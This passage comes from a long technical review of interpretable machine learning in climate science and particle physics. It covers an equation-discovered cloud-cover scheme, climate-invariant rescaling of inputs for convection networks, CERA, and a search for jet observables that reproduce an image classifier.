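The front also depends on the measure of complexity. The expressions ax and sin(exp(ax)) are equally simple by parameter count. If complexity meant the number of inputs, the chosen equation would not be on the front, because the four-input network is more accurate and uses one fewer input.

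### Sunlight and tropical rain

Beucler and colleagues built Pareto fronts for two other problems, and the same five inputs would not be enough for either. The first was calculating how much sunlight heats each level of the atmosphere. Every model received 26 quantities at each of 127 levels, so the front compares architectures rather than inputs. A cloud can shade everything below it and reflect light back up, so the heating at one level depends on the whole column. A network that passes through the column in both directions, applying the same rule at every level, did about as well as networks with ten times as many parameters.

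The second problem was to predict tropical rainfall over ocean cells about 139 km wide. Six physical inputs, such as sea-surface temperature and the total water vapour overhead, gave an R² of about 0.5. Adding their values from 15 and 30 minutes earlier raised it to 0.7. Adding a fine map of water vapour within the cell (1,024 values) raised it to 0.9. A short list of averages loses a lot of accuracy here because it leaves out how the storms are arranged.

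The best rainfall network compresses that map into two numbers, which the team interprets as a measure of how storms organise. The network learns these numbers during training, and they have no standard formula. They may be an example of the unnamed regularities that worry Boge.

### The ten-parameter equation

For the cloud equation, Grundner and colleagues gave the five best inputs to PySR, a symbolic regression program. From about 600 equations, which included results from a second program, they kept those that were accurate, readable and mostly consistent with physical rules, such as that cloud cover should not fall as humidity rises. The one they chose is

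f = I₁ + I₂ + I₃,

I₁ = 0.4435 + 1.159 (RH − 0.6025) − 0.0145 (T − 257.06) + 2.03 (RH − 0.6025)² + 0.00066 (T − 257.06)² (RH − 0.6025),

I₂ = 0.2 (G + 3) G²,

I₃ = −1 / (q_c/1.157 + q_i/0.307 + 1.06).

RH is relative humidity as a fraction, T is temperature in kelvin, G is the change in RH per km of height, and q_c and q_i are cloud water and cloud ice in mg per kg of air. Cloud cover is f, limited to between 0 and 1, or 0 if there is no condensate. I₁ has five fitted parameters, I₂ has two and I₃ has three. The table's count of 11 applies to the equation with rescaled inputs. The constants 0.6025 and 257.06 are the average humidity and temperature in the training data.

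I₁ describes how cloud cover varies around average conditions. Cloud cover rises with humidity, faster when the air is already moist, and generally falls with temperature. The last term strengthens the effect of humidity where the temperature is far from average, which increases cloud cover in the humid tropics near the surface and reduces it over the Sahara.

I₂ helps with marine stratocumulus, the thin sheets of low cloud off coasts such as those of California and Peru. Warm, dry air lies just above these sheets, so humidity drops sharply with height. For negative humidity gradients, I₂ peaks at −2 per km, where it adds 0.8 to the cloud cover. The team estimates a gradient of about −2.5 per km across the top of such a cloud on ICON's grid.

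I₃ is always negative and reduces cloud cover where condensate is scarce. It is −0.52 with 1 mg/kg of cloud water but only −0.23 with 1 mg/kg of ice. The difference arises because ice tends to be spread more thinly within the large cell, so the same average amount covers more of it. For example, an average of 1 mg/kg gives 50 per cent cover if half of the small cells hold 2 mg/kg each, but 5 per cent if a twentieth of them hold 20 mg/kg each.

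For a cell at 280 K with 80 per cent humidity, 20 mg/kg of cloud water and no ice, I₁ is 0.49 and I₃ is −0.05. If humidity does not change with height, I₂ is 0 and the cloud cover is 43 per cent. If humidity falls by 1 per km, I₂ is 0.40 and the cover is 83 per cent.

Reading the equation also reveals faults. Because I₁ is quadratic in humidity, it has a minimum, and below about 32 per cent humidity at average temperature, drying the air would add cloud. The team found this point by setting the derivative to zero, then held the humidity value fixed below it. The correction affects about 1 per cent of cases and does not reduce accuracy. The 24-input network makes the same error above 95 per cent humidity, where a similar repair would be difficult. The equation still has another fault. At 300 K and 95 per cent humidity, it adds about half a percentage point of cloud per degree of warming, although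 under the team's rules warming should not increase cloud cover.

### Transfer to other data

Grundner and colleagues tested the models on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. Its mix of cloud water and ice differs from that in the training simulations. Without refitting, every model did badly, with an R² below 0.15. The team then refitted each model to samples of ERA5 and measured its squared error on the whole set.

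| Model | After one column of air at one time | After 100 columns at all times |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen equation | 148 | 62 |
| Five-input network | 200 | 29 |
| Six-term polynomial | 255 | 106 |

The equation adapts best to this distribution shift when data are very limited, but the network already performed better with data from a single column at 32 different times. The equation's advantage would therefore matter mainly where measurements are very scarce.

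All the models were trained at 80 km, but they did better on finer grids of 40 and 20 km without refitting. At 20 km, the equation and the six-input network were the best. The 24-input network was no longer ahead, perhaps because it relies on many vertical derivatives and the team had not averaged these data vertically.

### Inside a running climate model

In a running model, the cloud scheme changes the radiation, which changes the temperature and humidity that the scheme receives next. A scheme that works well on stored data can therefore fail in use. When Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) put the equation into ICON's atmosphere model for *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, it at first produced far too much cloud.

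They then adjusted 24 parameters, ten of them in the equation, to bring global averages closer to observations. An optimisation program started with two-day simulations and worked up to a full year, so that it could use little computation to correct errors that appear quickly. The team tuned one version of the original model in the same way and another by hand, then ran all three models for 1979–1999 with observed sea temperatures.

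| Error in the 20-year average | New equation | Original, tuned automatically | Original, tuned by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover (percentage points) | 9.87 | 11.66 | 12.64 |
| Temperature (K) | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Rain (mm per day) | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Total water vapour (kg/m²) | 2.19 | 2.06 | 2.03 |

The equation reduced the cloud error by 15 per cent compared with the automatically tuned original model. The error fell most over the Southern Ocean, by 76 per cent, and fell by 50 per cent off Chile and Peru. The tuning targets included cloud cover in the south-east Pacific, which helps explain the improvement off Chile and Peru, but the original model had the same target. The original also had five fewer parameters to adjust, so some of the equation's advantage may come from extra flexibility. Both versions produce too much cloud near the poles, and the equation makes this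 worse over Canada and Greenland. Simulated temperature and rain are nearly the same in both versions.

The team did not run a neural network in the same model, so nobody knows whether the networks, which were more accurate on stored data, would also have been more accurate there. A network would also have been harder to tune, because it lacks a small set of physically meaningful parameters.

To test a warmer climate, Grundner and colleagues raised sea temperatures by 4 K. Cloud tops rose and low cloud thinned over much of the globe, as most climate models predict, and total cloud cover fell by 1.65 per cent. The result is plausible, but there are no observations of such a climate to check it against. The tuning also changed a coefficient that matters here. The temperature coefficient went from −0.0145 to −0.0265, so at average humidity, with the other inputs fixed, a degree of warming now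 removes 2.65 percentage points of cloud instead of 1.45. The paper calls the change slight, yet it nearly doubles the direct effect of warming, and it came from fitting today's climate. (Rescaling inputs so that they keep the same range as the air warms is a separate remedy, which researchers have tried for convection.)

### Whether a short equation explains clouds

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, argue that researchers who search for equations often confuse a short equation with one they understand. They find that these researchers use "interpretable" to mean that an equation has few terms, that its behaviour is easy to predict over a wide range of inputs, or that its terms describe a known physical mechanism. They think science needs the third kind of interpretability and doubt that a discovery can have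 it without prior knowledge.

The cloud equation clearly has the first two properties, but its three parts differ in the third. I₃ comes closest to having it. The greater effect of ice surprised the team, but they could derive it from how water and ice are distributed in the detailed simulation. The derivation also depended on how they had defined a cloudy cell. There is much less reason to think I₁ describes a mechanism, since a polynomial like this can approximate any smooth function near a point. Its coefficients are not constants of nature either, as tuning inside ICON cut the first from 0.44 to 0.12.

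I₂ has a convincing physical explanation, but the data barely support its exact form. The second equation in the table has almost the same terms for humidity, temperature and condensate, but uses 0.36 G² in place of 0.2 (G + 3) G². Its squared error is 107, compared with 104 for the chosen equation. Where humidity rises by 1 per km (G = 1), the chosen equation adds 80 percentage points of cloud and the second adds 36. Removing I₂ and refitting the remaining terms raises the squared error by only 18 on the original simulations and does not raise it on ERA5.

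*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand a model's inner workings and how it reaches its predictions. The cloud equation does better by this definition, because anyone with a calculator can work through it. Rowan and Doostan, however, are asking about the workings of the atmosphere, which a formula can reproduce without explaining. A direct test of I₂ would compare the two equations in cells where humidity rises steeply with height, which are common just above the sea.

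## Convection in a warmer climate

Climate models also need a parameterization for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces thunderstorms. Storms heat the air, dry it at some heights and moisten it at others. As with cloud cover, a neural network can learn these effects from a simulation with a finer grid. The network usually takes the temperature and humidity at about 30 levels in one column of air and predicts the rate of heating and moistening at each level.

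Climate models exist largely to simulate climates that nobody has observed, so such a network will face distribution shift. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science Advances* in 2024) describes an earlier network that handled 1 to 2 K of warming but made large errors at 4 K.

### Air outside the training range

Warmer air can hold more water vapour before the vapour condenses. The saturation humidity grows by a fraction L/(R_v T²) per degree, where L is the latent heat of vaporisation (2.5 million J/kg), R_v is the gas constant of water vapour (461 J/kg per K) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 280 K this is 6.9 per cent, or roughly 7. At 7 per cent per degree, the saturation humidity rises by a factor of 1.07⁴ = 1.31 over 4 K and 1.07⁸ = 1.72 over 8 K.

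| | Training climate | 4 K warmer | 8 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation humidity (g/kg) | 12.5 | 16.4 | 21.5 |
| Specific humidity (g/kg) | 10.0 | 13.1 | 17.2 |
| Relative humidity | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The problem is worst in the tropics. Mid-latitude air that warms by 8 K may resemble subtropical air in the training data, but the training data contain nothing like the warmest and wettest tropical air in the warmer climate.

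How a model handles air unlike any in its training data depends on the type of model. A random forest returns the outputs of the closest training cases, so it underestimates anything more extreme. A linear regression extends its linear fit. A neural network also extrapolates, but its training barely constrains how, and networks with similar predictions in the training climate can give very different ones outside it. Beucler and colleagues mention two networks that transferred well to a warmer climate, one for ocean currents and one for classifying thunderstorms. Both relied heavily on velocities, which change little with warming.

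Beucler and colleagues call specific humidity and temperature "raw data", but both are physical inputs. A physical meaning therefore doesn't make an input robust.

### Three rescaled inputs

The team replaced three inputs with quantities whose distributions should change less as the climate warms. Specific humidity q became relative humidity,

RH = 1.61 p q / e_sat(T),

where p is the pressure, e_sat is the vapour pressure at saturation and 1.61 is the ratio of the gas constants of water vapour and dry air.

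Temperature became plume buoyancy, the upward acceleration of air that has risen from near the surface without mixing with its surroundings:

B = g (h_plume − h_sat) / (κ c_p T).

Here g is gravity and c_p is the heat capacity of air. The plume keeps the energy it had near the surface, h_plume = L q₀ + c_p T₀, where q₀ and T₀ are the humidity and temperature there. The surrounding air at height z would have the energy h_sat = L q_sat + c_p T + g z if it were saturated. The factor κ = 1 + L² q_sat / (R_v c_p T²) accounts for the part of the plume's extra energy that is in water vapour rather than heat.

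Suppose the air near the surface is at 300 K and holds 16 g/kg of vapour. The surroundings at a height of 5.8 km are at 267 K, with a saturation humidity of 4.8 g/kg. Then h_plume is 341.2 kJ/kg, h_sat is 337.0 kJ/kg and κ is 1.91. The plume is about 2.2 K warmer than the air around it, and B is 0.08 m/s². When the whole column warms, h_plume and h_sat both rise, so their difference changes much less than the temperature does.

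The third input is the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries from the surface into the air. The team divided it by the latent heat of vaporization, L, times the near-surface saturation deficit, q_sat − q. With a flux of 100 W/m² and a deficit of 4 g/kg, the result is 0.01 kg per square metre per second. At the same wind speed and relative humidity, 4 K of warming raises both the flux and the deficit by 31 per cent, so the result stays the same and depends mainly on the wind. The scaling works less well over land, where evaporation also depends on soil and plants.

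Beucler and colleagues used the Hellinger distance to measure how far each distribution moves. It is 0 for identical distributions and 100 per cent for distributions that don't overlap. The table compares two simulations of an aquaplanet, a planet covered entirely by ocean. The surface is 8 K warmer in one than in the other.

| Input | Distance before rescaling | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
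| Humidity at 600 hPa (about 4 km) | 35% | 8% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km) | 64% | 15% |
| Temperature at 150 hPa (about 14 km) | 34% | 42% |
| Latent heat flux | 15% | 10% |

High in the atmosphere, plume buoyancy shifts more than temperature did, though it shifts less in the team's other two models. A small distance also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Dividing the latent heat flux by near-surface humidity instead of the deficit gave a slightly smaller distance here but worse predictions in the warmer climate.

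Rescaling temperature seemed to do harm when the team tried it alone, and helped only once they had also rescaled humidity. Testing each change separately would have led them to reject a useful input.

### Errors with and without rescaling

Beucler and colleagues used simulations from three climate models. The first was the aquaplanet, in which each large grid cell contains a small storm simulation with 4 km spacing. The second added continents and seasons to the same design. The third was also covered by ocean, but it simulated storms on a fine grid across the whole domain, and the team averaged the results onto cells 96 km wide. They ran the first two models at the reference temperature, 4 K below it and 4 K above it. For the third, they had only the reference climate and the one 4 K colder.

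The networks for the first two models had 64 inputs, 120 outputs and about 123,000 parameters. The next table gives the mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴, of models trained only on the coldest aquaplanet. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and batch normalisation rescales the data in each training batch.

| Model | Same climate | 8 K warmer | Same temperature, with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
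| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, rescaled inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rescaled inputs, with dropout and batch normalisation | 198 | 483 | 224 |

With the original inputs, the network is more accurate than linear regression in the cold climate it was trained on, but has nearly three times the regression's error after 8 K of warming. Rescaling the inputs removes four fifths of the network's error in the warm climate, bringing it down to 422, without increasing its error in the cold one. Convection is stronger and harder to predict in warm air, so the fair comparison is with a network trained in the warm climate, which had an error of 362. Most of the improvement came from using relative humidity, which cut the error in the tropics by a factor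 of 5 to 10 before the team rescaled anything else.

The rescaled inputs add no information about the column, so the gain comes from how the network extrapolates. When the training data included both the cold and the warm climate, the rescaled networks still had the lower error in about 95 per cent of trials.

In the model with continents, rescaling reduced the error after 8 K of warming from 709 to 292, again with no loss in the training climate. Rescaling was much less reliable when the geography changed instead of the temperature. A network trained on the cold aquaplanet and tested on the cold planet with continents did worse than linear regression until Beucler and colleagues added dropout and batch normalisation. In the opposite direction, rescaling raised the error from 247 to 312, although they write that it helps both ways. Each transformation removes one known effect of warming,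 and there is no reason to expect it to correct for mountains or dry soil as well.

### Whether the networks became more local

Beucler and colleagues then compared the networks using SHAP, one of the two attribution methods from the ocean studies. With the original inputs, predicted heating at one level depended on temperature and humidity through most of the lower 12 km of the atmosphere. Some of this dependence is reasonable, because storms start near the surface and rise. But moisture high up also appeared to influence moistening far below, which the team suspected reflected correlations between levels rather than causation. With the rescaled inputs, SHAP attributed heating at a level mostly to buoyancy and relative humidity close to that level.

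Some of this locality comes from how the inputs are defined. Buoyancy at 5.8 km already depends on the temperature and humidity near the surface, so a network that uses only the local buoyancy is still using distant information, and its locality doesn't mean that convection itself is local. Defining the inputs this way helps with tracing, because a known formula handles the link to the surface and the network has less to learn.

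The weights of the linear regression and the average gradients of the network did not confirm the pattern, since both suggested that the rescaled models still depended on distant levels. As in the ocean studies, the methods measure different things, so both results may be correct. But the team used an approximate form of SHAP that treats inputs as independent, although temperatures at different heights are strongly correlated. The greater locality is a plausible reason for the better transfer, but the attributions alone do not establish this.

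### Removing inputs that reverse cause and effect

*Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that took humidity and temperature at every level as inputs. The network made its climate simulation crash after six days, even in the climate it was trained on. Brenowitz and Bretherton had earlier fixed the problem by removing upper-atmosphere humidity and temperature from the inputs.

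The likely explanation is that storms moisten the upper air. Moist upper air and heavy rain occur together in stored data, so a network can use one to predict the other. In a running simulation, the network's prediction changes the upper air, which becomes part of its next input. Suppose for simplicity that upper humidity always equals the rain of the previous step, and that the network predicts rain as 1.05 times upper humidity. Its error on stored data is only 5 per cent, but in a running simulation rain grows by 5 per cent every half-hour step and is ten times too heavy after a day. A network that used moisture near the surface would not have this feedback, even with the same 5 per cent error.

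The upper levels help predict rain on stored data, so the benefit of removing them appears only when the network runs inside the model.

Brenowitz and colleagues also looked for a way to predict crashes. They approximated the network by a linear function for small disturbances and connected it to simple equations for atmospheric waves. Simulations crashed when the combined equations had growing waves that travelled faster than 5 metres per second, but growing waves that stayed in place did not cause a crash. This method traces a failure to an interaction between the network and the air's motion. SHAP and LRP cannot do this because they are applied to the network alone.

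Reversed causality does not explain every crash. The team also studied two networks with identical architectures, both trained on simulations with small storm models inside each cell. One ran for several years. The other, which was trained on a different version of the simulation and tuned less carefully, crashed within 2 to 15 days. Instabilities in this climate model did not seem to depend on the upper-level inputs.

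Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2024), in *Causally-Informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, automated the choice of inputs. In Iglesias-Suarez's published code, *CausalNNCAM*, an algorithm called PC1 searches for the causal drivers of each output separately in every column of the climate model's grid. It drops any candidate that is no longer statistically related to the output after accounting for the strongest other candidates. For example, if humidity at 5 km predicts heating only because it tracks humidity at 4 km, PC1 should drop the 5 km humidity.

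Such a test cannot distinguish a cause from a consequence on its own, because both stay related to the output, so the direction has to be inferred from timing. This is easier in the climate model used here, which records the state of the large cell before the small storm simulation responds. Unmeasured causes can still make the test's results misleading, and two nearly identical inputs remain hard to separate.

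*The key role of causal discovery to improve data-driven parameterizations* (Iglesias-Suarez, Eyring and colleagues, 2023), a conference summary, reports that climate simulations with the selected inputs were stable and clearly outperformed those with a network that used all the inputs. Running a network in a climate model is a stricter test than measuring its accuracy on stored data. But networks trained in the same way can behave very differently in a running model, so comparing a few networks gives weak evidence about the method that chose their inputs.

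### CERA's learned inputs

The strongest evidence against designing inputs by hand comes from *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025), in which the network learns its own rescaling. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each level into three numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the original values from them. A separate network predicts the effects of convection from two of the three. The third is for information that the decoder needs but that changes with the climate.

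Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and the prediction, as well as differences between climates in the distributions of the two numbers. Liu and O'Gorman measured these differences with the earth mover's distance. If one of the numbers takes the values 1, 2 and 4 in the training climate and 5, 2 and 3 in the warmer one, sorting the second list gives 2, 3 and 5. Each value is then 1 away from the matching value in the first list, so the distance is 1. If the penalty on these differences were too heavy, the encoder could make the distributions match by giving nearly the same number for all air, so the team used the largest weight that avoided this.

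CERA was tested on the same simulations that Beucler and colleagues used, of the ocean-covered world with storms simulated throughout. The scores are R², averaged over five kinds of output.

| Inputs to the prediction | Training climate | 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and plume buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Numbers learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

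In the warmer climate, hand-made inputs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that the original network lost, and CERA recovered more. The network with hand-made inputs underestimated both average and extreme rain throughout the tropics. CERA followed the reference closely above 300 mm per day, but it predicted too little rain between 40 and 300 mm per day and lost skill in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere.

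However, CERA's encoder, unlike the hand-made inputs, was trained using temperatures and humidities from the warmer climate, though not the convection there. In practice, those temperatures and humidities would have to come from another climate model, whose errors could affect the encoder. When Liu and O'Gorman included heating by radiation and scored only total heating and moistening, CERA and the hand-made inputs did about equally well in the warmer climate. The small lead in the training climate is less informative, because the test data were a random 5 per cent of the same simulation, so many test columns must closely resemble training columns.

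The numbers CERA's encoder produces have no assigned physical meaning, but more can be traced than in an ordinary hidden layer. The encoder applies the same function to each level separately, so each number depends only on the temperature and water content at that height, and anyone could plot it as a contour map. Neither number can be exactly relative humidity, which also depends on pressure, or plume buoyancy, which also depends on the air near the surface. A scientist could look for a formula that fits the map, and Liu and O'Gorman suggest symbolic regression as future work.

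An ordinary five-layer network makes the prediction from these numbers, so tracing an output through it still requires an attribution method. The numbers may also change when training is repeated. CERA's scores varied more between random starting points than those of the network with hand-made inputs, and Liu and O'Gorman think CERA may reach different solutions. A formula for one trained encoder might therefore not describe the next, whereas the definition of relative humidity stays the same.

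### Thousands of networks inside a climate model

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured in *Navigating the Noise* how much the choice of inputs matters in a running simulation. They trained 330 networks for each of nine configurations, with randomly chosen sizes and training settings. Each network then ran inside the aquaplanet model for a simulated year, or until the simulation crashed. The standard inputs included relative humidity, ozone, the north–south wind, the angle of the sun, and the heating and moistening from the previous step.

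| Configuration | Runs that lasted a year | Median temperature error of those runs (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inputs | 43% | 3.5 |
| Specific instead of relative humidity | 17% | 3.6 |
| Without the previous step | 10% | 4.3 |
| Without wind | 45% | 3.5 |
| Without ozone | 56% | 3.7 |
| Without the sun's angle | 54% | 3.3 |
| Standard inputs, trained in three climates | 70% | 3.2 |

All these runs used the reference climate, so relative humidity improves stability even without warming. One possible reason is that small errors accumulate until the simulated air leaves the training range. Going back to specific humidity cut survival from 43 to 17 per cent but raised the heating error on stored data by only 1.5 per cent, so that error was a poor guide to stability here.

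The sun's angle is almost redundant because incoming sunlight is also an input and the two are very highly correlated in daylight. Removing the angle made runs more stable. Ozone, by contrast, absorbs radiation and so affects the temperature of the upper atmosphere. Without it, more runs stayed stable but their temperatures were less accurate. A causal input can therefore make a simulation less stable, so knowing that an input is causal is not enough to decide whether to keep it. In this model ozone depends only on latitude and height, so the network may also have used it to infer location, as the ocean networks could with the Coriolis parameter.

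Choices unrelated to the inputs mattered as much. Training on absolute instead of squared errors raised survival to 75 per cent but raised the median error to 4.6 K. Removing dropout lowered the median error to 2.5 K and survival to 28 per cent. Both changes had reduced the error on stored data.

Of all 2,970 networks, the one with the smallest average temperature biases by latitude and height used specific humidity. A team that had trained only one network of each kind might have drawn the wrong conclusion. Lin and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the effect of ozone takes about 384 networks per configuration, while detecting the effect of dropout takes only 29. They describe their samples as at least a hundred times larger than usual, and cite the causal selection study as one of the studies with smaller samples.

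Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, repeated the experiment in a climate 4 K warmer than the training data, again with 330 networks per configuration. Only 4.5 per cent of the runs with specific humidity lasted a year, compared with 13 per cent of those with relative humidity. Adding wind, ozone and the sun's angle to relative humidity raised the share to 23 per cent, although these networks had larger errors on stored data from the warmer climate. In the reference climate, removing ozone or the sun's angle had helped. The two experiments differed in their other inputs and training settings, so an input's value seems to depend on these.

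The team concluded that these choices help but cannot replace training on several climates. They rescaled only humidity, so their experiment provides little evidence about how plume buoyancy or the rescaled heat flux would perform in a running model. It does show that a test on stored data is much easier to pass than one in a running model. Relative humidity removed most of the error from warming on stored data, but 87 per cent of the networks that used it crashed in the running model.

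Ordinary fully connected networks may be part of the problem. Lin, Yu and colleagues expect large improvements to require more sophisticated architectures, and point to the network in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024), which ran in a model with real geography. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) is about a $50,000 Kaggle competition, held in 2024, to improve such simulations. Entrants competed to reduce the error on stored data, but the experiments with dropout and absolute errors show that this goal can conflict with stability or accuracy in a running model.

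Lin, Bhouri and colleagues could measure errors under warming because they had a detailed simulation of their warmer aquaplanet to compare against. Grundner and colleagues had no such reference in their 2025 test of the cloud equation. Liu and O'Gorman evaluated CERA only on stored data and describe testing it in a running simulation as a key next step.

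## Seven observables in place of an image network for W boson jets

CERA's encoder learned useful numbers that have no names, so a scientist would have to look for their formulas afterwards. Particle physicists have automated a search of this kind. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) started with a network that classifies jets from images, then searched thousands of defined quantities for the few that would let a second network classify jets equally well.

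### Jets as images and as six numbers

A W boson often decays into a quark and an antiquark, each of which produces a spray of particles. If the boson is moving fast, the sprays overlap and the detector records a single jet. The angle between the sprays is roughly twice the boson's mass divided by its transverse momentum, the momentum at right angles to the beam. At a transverse momentum of 350 GeV, the angle is about 2 × 80/350, or 0.46 radians. The task is to distinguish these W jets from the far more common jets produced by single quarks and gluons, which usually have one core instead of two.

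A jet image is a map of the energy a jet leaves in the detector's cells. In *Jet Substructure Classification in High-Energy Physics with Deep Neural Networks*, Baldi, Bauer and colleagues (2016) used a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 raw inputs. They centred and rotated each image so that the network did not have to learn that a jet's orientation is irrelevant.

A high-level observable is a physical input computed from a jet's contents. Baldi and colleagues used six, and Faucett and colleagues later measured how well each one separates the two kinds of jet.

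| Observable | What it measures | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | Mass of the particle that made the jet | 0.898 |
| D₂, two versions | Three-particle spread relative to the cube of two-particle spread | 0.807 and 0.790 |
| N-subjettiness ratio | How much better two axes fit the energy than one | 0.662 |
| C₂, two versions | As D₂, but relative to the square | 0.660 and 0.604 |

Deep networks had already done better with raw inputs than with engineered ones on another task. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, simulated collisions that produce hypothetical new Higgs bosons. A deep network had an AUC of 0.880 on 21 raw inputs, mostly momenta, and 0.800 on seven masses computed from them. A network with a single hidden layer did worse on the raw inputs (0.733) than on the masses (0.777), so the advantage of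 raw inputs depended on the network's depth.

The gap is much smaller for W jets. In the 2016 study, the image network had an AUC of 0.953, and decision trees on the six observables had 0.950. Faucett and colleagues repeated the comparison using neural networks for both and got 0.9531 and 0.9504, so the image network misranks 4.7 per cent of pairs and the six-observable network 5.0 per cent.

At a setting that rejects 90 per cent of the background, the 2016 image network kept 87.8 per cent of W jets and the decision trees kept 86.5 per cent. Even this small gap can matter, because colliders are expensive to run.

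### Average decision ordering

Networks with the same AUC can make different mistakes, so Faucett and colleagues introduced average decision ordering (ADO) to compare their decisions. Each pair of one W jet and one background jet scores 1 if both networks put the jets in the same order, and 0 otherwise. The ADO is the average score over all such pairs. It measures how often two networks agree, whether or not their ordering is correct, whereas AUC measures how often a single network's ordering is correct.

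Here are invented scores for four jets, with the values of two candidate observables.

| Jet | Image network | Small network | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W jet 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| W jet 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| Quark jet 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Quark jet 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |

There are four pairs of a W jet and a quark jet. Each network gets three right, so both have an AUC of 0.75. They agree on the two pairs with quark jet 2 and differ on the two with quark jet 1, which gives an ADO of 0.5, as low as for two unrelated rankings. (An ADO below 0.5 means that one ranking is partly the reverse of the other, so the team subtracts it from 1.)

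On the two disputed pairs, the image network ranks W jet 1 above quark jet 1 and W jet 2 below it. Candidate A agrees with the network on both pairs, and candidate B agrees on only one. The search would therefore choose A, although A alone has an AUC of 0.5 and B ranks all four pairs correctly. The method copies the image network, including its mistakes. Faucett and colleagues justify this by arguing that a well-trained image network is close to the best possible classifier, so nobody could reliably correct most of its mistakes.

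### The search loop

The search works as follows.

1. Train the image network once and leave it fixed.
2. Train a small network on the observables chosen so far.
3. Collect the pairs that the two networks order differently.
4. On those pairs alone, compute each candidate's ADO with the image network.
5. Add the candidate with the highest ADO, retrain the small network and return to step 3.

The team stops when the small network's AUC matches the image network's or the ADO is close enough to 1. Each round requires training only one network, whereas the sequential selection used for cloud cover required one for every remaining candidate. There are about 6 trillion possible pairs of jets, so the team uses random samples of 50 million pairs.

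### Energy flow polynomials

The candidates came from a family that Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017), in *Energy flow polynomials*, had introduced. Each polynomial corresponds to a drawing of dots joined by lines. A dot stands for a sum over all the particles in the jet, weighted by z, the particle's share of the jet's momentum. A line multiplies by θ, the angle between two particles. One line between two dots, with the angle squared, gives

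Σ_a Σ_b z_a z_b θ_ab².

If two particles each carry half the transverse momentum of a 350 GeV jet and are 0.46 radians apart, the sum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.46², or 0.106, where the factor of 2 comes from counting the pair in both orders. For narrow jets, the mass is approximately the transverse momentum times the square root of half this sum. Here that is 350 × 0.23, or about 80 GeV, which is the mass of the W boson.

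The drawing also shows how many separate directions a jet must have before the polynomial is above zero. This is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. A triangle needs three, so its polynomial is zero for a jet with exactly two directions, because two of its three particles must lie in the same direction, with no angle between them.

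Faucett and colleagues added two adjustable exponents, replacing z with z^κ and θ with θ^β. A κ of 2 emphasises particles with a large share of the momentum, and a κ of 0 counts all particles equally. They combined 509 drawings with 15 settings of the exponents and removed duplicates, which left 7,545 candidates.

### The seventh observable

The first search started from the six standard observables. Their network's ADO with the image network was 0.971, so the two ordered 2.9 per cent of pairs differently. On these pairs the best match was

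Σ_a Σ_b Σ_c Σ_d z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad),

which corresponds to a triangle with a fourth dot attached to one corner. The triangle makes the sum zero for a jet with only two directions. An ideal W jet has two, so the observable measures departures from that pattern. The squares make it depend mostly on energetic particles: if a particle's share of the momentum halves, the terms containing it fall by a factor of at least four. The square root gives more relative weight to small angles.

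| Inputs | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard observables | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| The seventh alone | 0.8031 | not given |
| All seven | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Image | 0.9531 | 1 |

The AUC of 0.9528 has an uncertainty of 0.0003, so the gap in AUC has essentially closed. The ADO has hardly changed, so the new network is more accurate than the previous one but not noticeably more similar to the image network. Faucett and colleagues nevertheless write that they have nearly duplicated the image network's strategy.

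According to the published figures, before the seventh observable was added, the image network was right and the small network wrong on about 1.6 per cent of all pairs, while the opposite was true of 1.3 per cent. The image network was therefore right on only about 55 per cent of the pairs on which the two networks disagreed. Adding the seventh observable reduced that share to nearly half, but the number of disputed pairs stayed almost the same. Some of this disagreement may come from chance variation in training. Comparing two separately trained copies of the image network would show how much.

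Other observables would also have worked in place of the seventh. On the disputed pairs, the chosen observable had an ADO of 0.6207, and the number of occupied cells in the jet, which is far simpler, had an ADO of 0.6205. Adding that count instead gives an AUC of 0.9525. Eight of the ten best candidates were formulas like the chosen one, with a triangle, squared momentum shares and square roots of angles.

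Faucett and colleagues tentatively suggest that the triangle formulas help by describing the W jets more precisely, since these have two cores. They suggest that the particle count helps by describing the background more precisely, since gluon jets tend to contain more particles than quark jets. This is plausible, but the search cannot show which of these quantities the image network relies on, just as the aftershock scores could not separate stress from distance.

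### Infrared and collinear safety

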